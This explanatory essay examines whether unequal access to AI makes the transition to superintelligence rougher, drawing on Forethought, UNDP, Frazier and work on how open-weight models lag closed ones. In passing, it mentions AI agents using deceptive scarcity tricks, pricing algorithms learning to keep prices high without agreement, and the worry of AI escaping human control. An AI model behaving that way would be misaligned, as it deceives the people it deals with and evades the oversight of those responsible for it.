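# Unequal access to powerful technologies and the smoothness of the transition to superintelligence

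## What unequal access and a smooth transition mean

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The transition is the period in which AI goes from today's systems to that level and society adjusts to it. People who study this period disagree about whether its course depends on who gets powerful technologies early and how many people understand what is happening. Some expect unequal access to make the transition rougher. Others think gaps in access will close by themselves, that they serve a purpose, or that focusing on them distracts from the question of who owns the technology.

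Definitions of superintelligence differ. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. They set a much lower bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system roughly as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. They suggest that the transition from AGI to superintelligence may be better described as a series of upheavals than as one great step.

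A new capability changes little outside the laboratory until people use it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, therefore separates capability, deployment and societal transformation. The gaps between them can be long. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the study cites, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now put AGI in the 2030s, so the survey's dates are outdated, but the 69-year gap still shows that many experts expected society to change much more slowly than the technology.

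### A century in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) for Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. To illustrate the problem of speed, they ask the reader to imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. In this timeline, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929.

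If everything sped up by the same factor, history would take the same course in less time. The danger comes from whatever doesn't speed up. People still need hours to think and years to learn, and terms of office and treaty negotiations still last for years. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a second version of their thought experiment, in which technology advances as it actually did over the century but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

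Forethought uses growth rates to estimate whether such an acceleration is coming. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls roughly tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run these models grows about two and a half times, so the research effort that AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year. To get a century of progress in a decade, total research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over those ten years. The figure is so high because each advance is harder to find than the last, and because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Forethought's cautious projection is a ten-million-fold rise in the decade after AI matches human researchers. Even after raising the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment, Forethought judges a century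 of progress in a decade more likely than not.

The weakest part of the projection is its starting condition, that AI can already do almost all the thinking that research requires. Nobody knows how much drug trials or factory construction would slow progress after that. Genewein and colleagues make a weaker claim, that nobody can rule out continued acceleration. They also mention the rival view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt. On that view, disputes over access to AI would probably look much like earlier ones over electricity or broadband.

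Some heads of AI companies now treat the mismatch as a present problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) then called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Major AI companies are still investing heavily in more capable systems, so the agreement is better evidence that these leaders are worried than that their companies are holding back.

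Speed also connects the transition to access, because good advice from AI might help people keep up with events. Forethought treats who will get that advice as an open question. It might be only the leaders of AI companies, or it might be anyone who can download a model. The people who lack access won't necessarily be poor. In 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing, American and British civil servants who worked on sensitive matters could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models.

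### The parts of access

An access gap is a difference between groups in whether, when, how well or how much they can use a technology. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed account of such gaps for AI. It covers AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, but its three dimensions of access (availability, quality and quantity) also apply to other AI systems.

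Availability has two layers, structural availability and accessibility. A system is structurally available in a place if it is on sale there, the law permits it and the infrastructure to run it exists. It is accessible to a particular person if they can then use it, given its price, its languages and their familiarity with computers. Access to a model does not guarantee access to a working agent, which also needs surrounding software that only a few providers do well. Some people choose not to use agents, for ethical or practical reasons, so a count of non-users overstates exclusion.

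For Sharp and colleagues, an agent's quality includes its core intelligence, speed, reliability, ability to use outside tools, and disposition, such as how aggressively it negotiates. They expect core intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, because intelligence limits how hard a task an agent can handle and tool use determines whether it can act or only advise. Cheaper computing may spread intelligence widely while a handful of firms still control the tools that make an agent useful, such as databases and payment systems.

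Quantity is how many agents a person or organisation can run at once. More agents can try more approaches in parallel, and some research finds that adding agents helps more on harder tasks. Several less capable agents can outperform a single better one. But when agents are very similar, their work overlaps and the returns from adding more fall sharply, so buying more agents gives only a limited advantage unless the buyer also knows how to vary and coordinate them.

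That knowledge is part of skill, which Sharp and colleagues treat as a complement to their three dimensions. Skill includes setting goals, checking results and knowing the field the agent is working in. Purely technical skill may matter less as people start to instruct agents in ordinary language. Knowledge of the field seems less likely to lose value, since someone still has to recognise a wrong answer.

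The timing of access should be considered separately, because a lot can change during even a short delay in a fast transition. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. That delay may seem tolerable at today's pace, but if technology moved ten times faster, as in the compressed century, four months would bring as much change as forty months do now.

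Suppose a baker and his landlord are renegotiating a lease, and both would tell a survey they use AI. The baker has a free chatbot on his phone. It works poorly in his first language, limits how many questions he can ask each day and cannot open local rent records. The landlord pays for a top model that can open them, and she has thirty agents search different groups of comparable leases overnight. She got the model months before anything as good reached the free service. She has also negotiated a hundred leases and can tell sound advice from plausible nonsense. If both let their agents do the bargaining, the baker may end up paying more rent because his agent is weaker. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence suggesting that the side with the weaker agent predictably loses.

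### Three gaps

Two useful measures of unequal access between countries are the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention or first use and its arrival in a given country, and the intensity of use once it has arrived. Wealth and law affect both. In June 2026 Anthropic had to suspend access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026).

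Within a country, access differs between income groups mainly because of price. Companies offer cheap or free basic versions to attract users and charge more for better reasoning, faster answers or a wider set of tools. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic systems alongside lasting inequality in the most valuable uses. That inequality matters less for tasks where a more capable system adds little benefit over a basic one.

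The third gap is between insiders at AI companies and everyone else, as much in what they know as in what they can use. In 2025, Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* described an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition but that the company would not release for months. The article warned that the public, policymakers and outside auditors cannot see the dangers of such systems. The longer version in AI Frontiers adds that some important systems may never be released. By late 2026, the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly far more capable than the public ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, citing the news outlet Axios, reports that one of them, a research version of Anthropic's Claude, helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis.

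Outsiders arguably catch up quickly in most cases. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* notes that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before release and kept its o1 model secret for ten months, but holds that competition has since pushed companies to release models soon after testing them. This argument is weaker when a release is no longer open to the public. According to Xataka, the most capable models of 2026 came out through staged access, in which selected users get a technology first and others get it later or with limits. Google at first gave only selected cybersecurity workers access to its Gemini 4 Argon model. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

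These gaps can move in opposite directions. A strong open-weight model might narrow the gap between rich and poor countries while a company's hidden system widens its staff's lead over everyone else. Cheaper subscriptions would not reduce that lead.

### What counts as smooth

The transition is smooth to the extent that it avoids violence, political reversal, severe economic dislocation and rushed decisions that nobody can undo. An observer could look for signs of each.

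The most obvious way a transition can fail to be smooth is through violence, such as wars, coups, riots, and attacks on people or data centres. Forethought describes one route to war in which a leading military power expects its rivals to build effective missile defences and strikes first, before it loses its advantage.

Political reversal means a backlash strong enough to overturn policy. Governments change course for many reasons, so a policy change does not necessarily indicate a backlash. In February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic. By April the White House was calling a meeting with the company productive, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use its Mythos model, according to Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a Bulgarian account of reporting by TIME magazine. That looks like a dispute between a government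 and a supplier. A backlash would have public support and would appear in election results, strikes and bans.

Dislocation appears in unemployment, wages and hiring, though it may not show up in national averages. Sharp and colleagues cite studies that find that the labour market as a whole is fairly stable, but that hiring for junior jobs has declined in the industries most exposed to AI.

Hurried, irreversible decisions are the hardest to observe, since they may cause no visible trouble when governments or companies make them. Forethought's examples include decisions about who commands automated armies, who may claim resources in space and what rights digital beings should have. Observers could at least check how long the decision-makers deliberated and whether they left a way to reverse the decision. The fair comparison for all these signs is with a world without the transition, which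 would have had some wars and recessions anyway.

A smooth transition can still be unjust or end badly. A ruler with a loyal automated police force might face no uprising, and the calm could last for generations. Forethought also describes a country that seizes resources in space before anyone else and comes to dominate other countries without attacking them, or even making them poorer in absolute terms. A rough period can also end well. The world came out of the chaos and tragedy of the last century richer, freer and better informed, though wiser decisions might have brought it further. Smoothness is therefore one value alongside justice, liberty and the quality of the world that follows, and someone could reasonably accept a rougher transition to avoid a permanent tyranny.

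### The positions in dispute

There are four main positions on access. The first is that unequal access makes the transition rougher, because people without access lose power and income to people who have it, which gives those left out a reason to resist. The second is that the gaps close as prices fall. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if computing costs drop fourfold a year, an AI task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years. The third is that staged access, in which vetted users go first, is safer, because the skills that help a researcher study a virus could also help someone make it deadlier. The fourth is that ownership and control matter more than access, because a person who only uses an AI system has little say over its rules, its updates or the profits.

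The dispute about awareness is separate from the one about access, since people can use AI every day without knowing where it may be heading. Public awareness is how widely people know what AI can do, where it may be going and what is at stake. AI literacy is different: it is a person's knowledge of how AI works and skill in using and judging it. Forethought wants more awareness, above all among decision-makers, so that they can plan before they are forced to act. Others worry that alarm will spread faster than understanding and lead to panic, bad laws or a faster AI race.

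## The case that unequal access makes the transition rougher

Unequal access to a technology can do great harm without causing any disorder. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed the obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, 2026). Other doctors had only far more dangerous methods for difficult births. A Flemish surgeon published a similar device in 1723, and within a decade doctors in Europe had adopted it. The secrecy must have led to many deaths, but people were hardly in a position to protest because they didn't know the forceps existed.

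Anyone who argues that unequal access makes the transition to superintelligence rougher has to explain how one group's loss turns into trouble for everyone. The five main explanations rely on quite different assumptions.

### Loss of consent

Kevin Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, warns that the United States may become a country where justice, opportunity and self-government go to whoever has the largest AI budget. He calls this a "tokenocracy", after tokens, the snippets of text AI companies use to measure a model's output. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, thinks Americans are splitting into those who use AI and those who bear its burdens.

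Frazier's example is Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo. Her landlord's lawyer used AI to draft an eviction notice, her insurance company used it to deny her claim, and her largest competitor used it to cut costs and undercut her prices. Maria has a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges. Frazier thinks this gap in access could decide whether she stays in business.

Frazier is mainly concerned with justice and lost opportunity. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) connects unequal access more clearly to a rougher transition. It argues that the AI industry needs broad social permission for its plans, including more data centres, more automation at work and AI in schools and government. If investors, technology companies and expert users take most of the gains while everyone else puts up with the disruption, people may refuse that permission. Some communities are already putting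 up barriers to new data centres, according to the telecoms consultant Doug Dawson in CircleID's *Why AI Adoption May Become the Defining Digital Divide*. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, warn that unemployment and inequality could lead to political polarisation and a backlash against AI progress.

All this assumes that people would accept the downsides of AI if they had better access to it, which Axios' own figures give some reason to doubt. Nearly half of American adults now use chatbots, yet trust has fallen as use has grown. In Pew Research Center polling, 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly and only 16 per cent expected it to benefit society over the next 20 years.

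Defenders of the argument can reply that the number of users is a poor measure of what those users gain. Most people use chatbots for basic searches, and only about one in eighteen of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users pays for it. In *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution describes a divide in access to intelligence itself and warns that falling prices alone won't close it.

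That reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. If consent depends on benefits that people notice in their own lives, a better chatbot may do little to win it. Someone who has lost her job to automation, or whose electricity bill has gone up because of a data centre, could have an excellent AI model on her phone and still vote to stop the next data centre.

### Agents against agents

Sharp and colleagues think AI agents differ from earlier technologies in two ways. An owner can delegate work to many agents at once, which is more like directing a workforce than using a better tool. Agents can also compete directly with other people's agents by negotiating, bidding and planning for their owners. A baker whose agent is weaker than his landlord's could be at a disadvantage when they discuss the lease, whereas an old computer was never much of a handicap there.

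Shopping websites already often hide information or falsely suggest that products are scarce, and companies' agents could use these tricks faster and more widely than any human sales team. Pricing algorithms can also learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the companies that run them. In politics, someone with enough agents could flood a public consultation or write propaganda for each voter, and officials might no longer be able to tell what the public wants.

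Unequal help can matter a great deal in the legal system. According to Frazier, having a lawyer makes an immigrant in removal proceedings 35 percentage points less likely to have to leave the United States. In eviction cases, landlords usually have lawyers and tenants usually don't. Large law firms are now developing their own AI models, while people who represent themselves are unsure whether they may use AI.

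The strength of this argument depends on how often the better agent keeps its advantage. Many tasks involve no opponent, and a basic agent may do those as well as an expensive one. Free agents could even help the weaker side by comparing prices, exposing deceptive offers or claiming benefits people didn't know they could get.

Even in a contest, a large improvement for the weaker side may matter more than the remaining gap. Frazier cites a study by the Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko in which law professors compared answers to complex legal questions and preferred the AI's answers to their colleagues' 75 per cent of the time. A tenant who has never been able to afford a lawyer would gain a great deal from help of that quality, probably more than her landlord, who already has a lawyer. But tenants will benefit only if they can get such systems and courts let them use them, and Frazier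 doubts that this will happen under present conditions.

Societies already tolerate large differences in the quality of lawyers and financial advisers that people can afford, and Sharp and colleagues leave open whether agents call for a stricter standard. Scale is one reason they might. Even an excellent lawyer can take only so many cases, whereas a large landlord with enough agents could contest every clause with every tenant at the same time. Courts may offer little help, because the harm can build up from many small disadvantages, none of which is a clear legal wrong. People who keep losing and have nobody to sue may turn to politics, and the trouble would then look much like the loss of consent that Axios describes.

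### Undefended parties

A lack of access can cause trouble even if nobody resents it. Suppose criminals use AI to find weaknesses in software and a small hospital can't afford the AI tools that would find them first. The criminals break into the hospital's systems and use them to attack its suppliers, some of them abroad. The suppliers may suffer even if their own defences are excellent.

Dennis and colleagues see this as a selfish reason for leading countries to share. If they give others AI tools for cyber defence, fewer attacks will spread back to them. AI that analyses public health data could also detect an outbreak before it crosses a border. The United States already shares data on objects in space with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions, which makes sense even if the United States and China don't trust each other much.

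*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early proposal for a joint international AI project, argued that states outside a technology race were likely to suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI systems. Sharp and colleagues expect something similar among individuals, because people with few alternatives are likely to depend more on their agents and so lose more if an agent performs badly or the service goes down.

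People who investigate AI incidents also need access to powerful AI. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, Frazier describes a 91-page report by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research on an AI incident that another speaker compared to a chemical spill. The two organisations worked unpaid, without all the relevant files, and used $400,000 in credits supplied by OpenAI. If investigators depend on an AI company for the resources to study its systems, the public is poorly protected against that company's mistakes.

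This part of the case applies only to failures that spread, such as cyberattacks and epidemics. Many other harms stay local. If farmers in a village get bad advice from a cheap AI model, the village suffers, but this probably doesn't disrupt the transition elsewhere.

Another serious objection to sharing more capable systems is that doing so can spread danger as well as protection. A system that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Some people worry less about misuse than about AI that escapes human control. They think every additional group that can build or modify a very powerful system creates another chance of disaster, even if all the groups mean well.

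One reply is that countries and companies can share protection without handing over the whole capability. They could send the hospital repaired software, warn a health ministry about an outbreak, or offer a specialised tool over a connection that they monitor and can cut off. That should work well for known problems, but less well if the hospital has to respond to new attacks within minutes, because it would then need something close to the general system that the supplier is afraid to share.

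### Rivalry between states

If a government believes that AI will soon give a rival lasting military and economic dominance, it could try to catch up, steal the technology, build more weapons or attack the rival's data centres before it's too late. The leading country might hide its progress to avoid an attack, but then the other side would have to guess how far ahead it is and might assume the worst. Forethought's scenario of a strike before missile defences are ready follows the same reasoning.

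Even without a war, the competition could be dangerous. Dennis and colleagues note that being first with a new AI system can bring large commercial and political advantages, so governments and companies may take more risks than would be good for the world. In 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggested that a "Frontier AI Collaborative" could give countries a legitimate way to use powerful AI, which might reduce instability between them. The paper called this idea speculative.

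Whether sharing would calm a race depends on what the leader shares. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which sharing technology makes a race more intense, because a country that was too far behind to compete now has a chance of winning. Suppose, for illustration, that the country behind gains 100 if it wins and nothing otherwise, and that it gives up 15 to compete. With a 10 per cent chance of winning, it can expect to lose 5 by competing (0.1 × 100 − 15), so it stays out. If the leader shares technology that raises this chance to 30 per cent, the country can expect to gain 15 (0.3 × 100 − 15), so it joins the race.

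Now suppose the leader also promises the other country 20 from its own winnings if it stays out. Staying out becomes the better choice, since 20 is more than 15. Dennis and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which leading states commit to sharing financial gains and useful technologies. But if the other country thinks there is only an even chance that the leader will pay, the promise is worth 10, and racing is the better choice again.

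Such a promise would be hard to make believable. A country that had won total superiority through AI could break its word with few consequences, and its rivals would know this in advance. Payments for restraint might also tempt governments to start AI programmes in order to be paid to stop. Money may not help at all if a government's main fear is conquest, so Dennis and colleagues also discuss reassurance, in which a dominant United States could offer rivals limited and conditional benefits to show that their basic economic and security interests would be safe.

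This argument applies to only a few countries. Excluding a state from AI can start a war only if that state is strong enough to threaten the leader, and most of the countries with the least access are too weak to do so. Better access for poor countries would do little to keep the rivalry between the United States and China from becoming violent.

### Advantages that compound

An early lead in AI could also grow by itself. Sharp and colleagues describe how a dominant company might use its private data to build better agents, which would attract more users and bring in more data. It could also run more agents than its smaller rivals to automate its work and speed up its research. Individuals might see a similar "Matthew Effect", in which early advantages build on themselves. People with good agents could use them, for instance, to find better opportunities for their children or maintain a network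 of professional contacts.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) fears the same pattern between countries. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) is named after the split in the world economy that the Industrial Revolution caused in the nineteenth century. In 1800 most countries were poor, life expectancy was below 40 and there was almost no income gap between regions. By 1900 people in the industrial powers had much higher incomes and lived much longer than people elsewhere.

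UNDP thinks gaps in capability and vulnerability could produce a similar split today. About a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are still offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic spreadsheet calculation, while China alone holds nearly 70 per cent of the world's AI patents. The people and countries least prepared for AI may also suffer the most disruption. Women's jobs are nearly twice as likely as men's to be highly exposed to automation. Countries with weak, fossil-fuelled power systems might host data centres for foreign AI and get the pollution but little of the income. Dennis and colleagues add that AI could take away the advantage that cheaper labour gives many poorer countries in the world economy.

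A lead grows only if the people who have it use it to build something latecomers can't easily get. IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper your bill keeps going up* observes that last year's AI capability is becoming almost free while this year's stays expensive. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 of its engineers adopted a coding agent, so a small company might well have to wait for the cheaper version. If the wait stays the same length, the small company falls further behind only when its larger rival uses the time to collect data, sign long contracts or buy competitors.

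Cheap agents might also let new companies do work that once needed a large staff, which would weaken the leading companies. Whether this happens depends partly on who controls the infrastructure. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that this control will determine whether future applications come from entrepreneurs or from a few dominant companies.

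UNDP's comparison with the Industrial Revolution shows that a new technology can coincide with a huge split between countries, but some countries later caught up. Singapore, a British colony in 1900, is now the richest country in the Asia-Pacific region. A faster transition might leave less time to catch up, and it would make policy mistakes more likely. Sharp and colleagues point to the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments don't know early on what a technology will do, and by the time they find out, it is too entrenched to change.

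A compounding advantage becomes dangerous when people see it coming, since a group that expects to grow weaker every year has a reason to fight now. Otherwise, it could produce a stable hierarchy, which would be unjust but may not make the transition rough.

### Sharing benefits and access

Most people who accept some version of this case want to spread AI's benefits more widely. Dennis and colleagues identify three things that leading countries and companies could share internationally: the resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and training; access to finished systems, through apps, paid connections or open models; and some of the money from AI, for example through cash transfers or a global development fund.

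Of these options, money is the least likely to spread dangerous capabilities. It could help workers who lose their jobs, but it wouldn't directly give a small hospital better defences or a tenant a better agent. Access to finished systems could do both, although the supplier might withdraw it. Resources for development offer the most independence, but they are also the most likely to turn a country that is behind into a competitor in the race.

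Several proposals would give a share of AI's benefits to countries that accept safety rules. Dennis and colleagues compare them with Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise treats sharing as a way to bring countries that are not at the forefront of AI into a safety treaty. One version it describes would also require certified countries to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. That might persuade more governments to join, but it would do so by making exclusion worse for the rest, which is dangerous if the case against unequal access is right.

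Recipients also have reasons to be wary. A country that plans around promised AI services may be worse off than before if the supplier withdraws them, and a powerful supplier can use that threat to demand political favours. Dennis and colleagues mention that restrictive intellectual property clauses made it hard for recipients to adapt green technology transferred under the Kyoto Protocol. Leading countries have their own motives for sharing, since it can win them allies and customers. Both the United States and China have made it part of their foreign policy.

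UNDP's proposals would make poorer countries less dependent on any one supplier. UNDP wants neighbouring countries to pool computing power, data and models, for example in a shared cloud for AI research in Southeast Asia or a South Asian project to build models in local languages. It also warns against repeating One Laptop per Child, which delivered computers to places without enough trained teachers, local material or reliable connections. Many of those computers went unused. Where internet access is poor, UNDP would start with simpler tools, such as farming advice on basic mobile phones.

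Frazier proposes a "Token Floor" for the United States. The government would buy AI services in bulk and give every American a monthly allowance to spend with any certified provider. A charge on the largest AI companies or an existing fund for broadband access could pay for it. Sharp and colleagues warn that guaranteeing access through a single provider could lock people in and weaken competition, a problem Frazier tries to avoid by letting people choose their provider. Sharp and colleagues also discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that justice requires everyone to have an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people have better ones. Either policy would help Maria answer the eviction notice, though her landlord would still have more agents.

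Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make a moral case for sharing that doesn't depend on whether exclusion causes trouble. They argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, and that an opportunity to benefit is not enough. Their example of good practice is Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties. The design has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Advanced AI is harder to share than a seat belt design because recipients could use it to attack the company that shared it.

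All these schemes might be unnecessary if the market spreads AI quickly anyway. Dennis and colleagues take this possibility seriously because software spreads more easily than machines and the best-known chatbots were available in most countries by January 2025. Axios compares AI with electricity, which reached nearly 90 per cent of American urban homes by 1930 but only about 10 per cent of farms. Private utilities saw little profit in running lines to scattered rural customers, and connecting them took years of federal loans.

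## The case that gaps close as prices fall

Information technology may spread faster than electricity did. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects it to reach poorer people quickly because the performance a dollar buys grows exponentially. He accepts that the rich get new technology first, but thinks the early versions they get are flawed and overpriced.

Kurzweil made this argument in a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that Alan partly reprints in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*. Jaron Lanier and others had worried that new technologies would give the rich advantages that nobody else could have. Kurzweil replied that an information technology works badly at first and only an elite can afford it. It then works a little better and is merely expensive, later works quite well and is cheap, and eventually works extremely well and costs almost nothing. In the mid-1990s, a portable phone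 in a film showed that a character was rich or powerful. By 2005, mobile phones were common in many farming regions of Asia.

Kurzweil estimated that this process took about ten years in 2005. He expected it to take five years by about 2015 and two or three by about 2025, because he thought the pace of technological change doubled every decade. His dates deserve some caution, because in the same chapter he described people in the 2020s routinely carrying microscopic robots in their blood to keep them healthy.

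Even a temporary gap can be terrible for the people who have to wait. Kurzweil's own example is AIDS drugs, which at first worked poorly and cost tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year. By 2005 they worked reasonably well and cost close to $100 a year in poor countries. Millions of people had died by then, and Kurzweil called it tragic that rich countries hadn't done more to share the drugs. Honigmann, reviewing Kurzweil's later book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, calls him "a master of all sciences except politics". The AIDS example lends some support to that criticism, because governments could have shortened the wait.

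*Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (Ting and Kurzweil, 2014) is an exchange of letters between Kurzweil and Joseph Ting, a public health academic in Queensland, about technologies that might extend life or improve the mind. Ting feared that enhanced people would outdo, outlive and perhaps exploit those who couldn't afford to join them. Kurzweil answered that information technology gets about 50 per cent cheaper at a steady rate, and that the world now had some six billion mobile phones. In the last published letter, Ting accepted the point about phones but said it didn't address his worry. An average buyer in sub-Saharan Africa might have a phone that couldn't go online, while a rich buyer had the latest iPhone. He argued that the best and cheapest versions would both improve, but the difference in quality between them would remain.

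Kurzweil compares poorer people with earlier generations, while Ting compares them with the rich of their own day, so both could be right. Kurzweil told a student in 2011 that a child in Africa with a smartphone could get more information than the American president could 15 years before (Gonzalez and Kurzweil, 2011, *Will human intelligence amplication widen the divide between 'haves' and 'have nots'?*). He hasn't changed his mind, and in a 2024 interview excerpted by Currier (2024) he said the issue "goes away over time".

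### How fast prices have fallen

AI prices have fallen faster than Kurzweil's rule would predict. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running AI models on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. Comparing models with similar scores, they found that the cost of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. At that rate, a job that cost $100 one year would cost between $10 and $20 the next, compared with $50 if prices halved each year.

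The estimates are rough, particularly for programming, where there are too few data to rule out the possibility that costs didn't fall at all. How fast costs fall also depends on the level of ability. On the science test, the cost of achieving scores in the highest range fell about 31-fold a year, but the cost for the lowest range fell less than twofold. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers a longer period and finds that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year.

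Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold annual fall in prices to better algorithms and the rest of the fall to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Better algorithms are hard to take back once other companies know them, but competition can weaken. In August 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek raised its prices for model output by 2.3 to 4.6 times, which Mozilla describes as the first rise in the list price of an open model.

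### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are the strongest evidence that late users can catch up. Any company with enough hardware can run one, so a seller who charges too much will lose customers to a cheaper competitor.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag by how much earlier a closed model reached the same score on a broad index of ability. By that measure, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla put the lag at 4.4 months in September, close to the four months Epoch AI found.

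These delays are far shorter than the two or three years Kurzweil expected by now, but they measure something narrower. He was counting the years until almost everyone had a technology, whereas these delays end as soon as someone publishes a model's weights. Few people could run such a model at home. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Raschka's leader, needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips, as Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best model that fits on a single chip trails the leaders by much more than four months. Most users of the top open models therefore depend on a company to host them, though they can choose which company.

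The lag also looks longer on tests that developers can't see in advance. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, divides each of 17 tests into score levels and measures the time between the first closed model reaching a level and the first open model reaching it. The recent lag is four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private tests. One likely reason is that developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on material close to the public questions. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, which sometimes serve them badly.

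Sources also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows it falling on one index from almost ten months at the end of 2024 to between two and three and a half by mid-2026. The LessWrong analysis finds that it has grown since January 2025. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested it could reach nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies have got better at stopping rivals from training models on their models' answers. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so how far they lag affects late users everywhere.

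Developers may not always release their models' weights. They are taking longer to release them after announcing a model and are attaching stricter conditions, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk that @IT summarises in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. None of these estimates include models that companies keep to themselves.

### When a shorter delay narrows the gap

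A shorter delay doesn't necessarily leave late users closer to early ones, because the technology may also be improving faster. Suppose capability doubles every *d* months and late users get each new level *L* months after early users do. Capability doubles *L/d* times during the wait, so early users are always ahead by a factor of 2^(*L/d*).

If late users get access 24 months after early users and capability doubles every 12 months, it doubles twice during the wait, so early users are ahead by a factor of four. If the delay falls to 6 months and the doubling time to 3, late users wait a quarter as long but are still behind by a factor of four. The relative gap narrows only if the delay shrinks proportionally faster than the doubling time. If the delay fell to 6 months while the doubling time stayed at 12, the factor would fall to about 1.4.

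These numbers are illustrative. Capability has no natural unit, and a model with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as useful. Still, the formula helps test Kurzweil's argument. With a ten-year delay and performance doubling every year, early users would be ahead by a factor of about 1,000. If the delay fell to two and a half years and performance still doubled every year, the factor would be less than six. But Kurzweil also argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially, so doubling times should shrink too. If the doubling time fell by the same proportion as the delay, from twelve months to three, the factor would be back at about 1,000.

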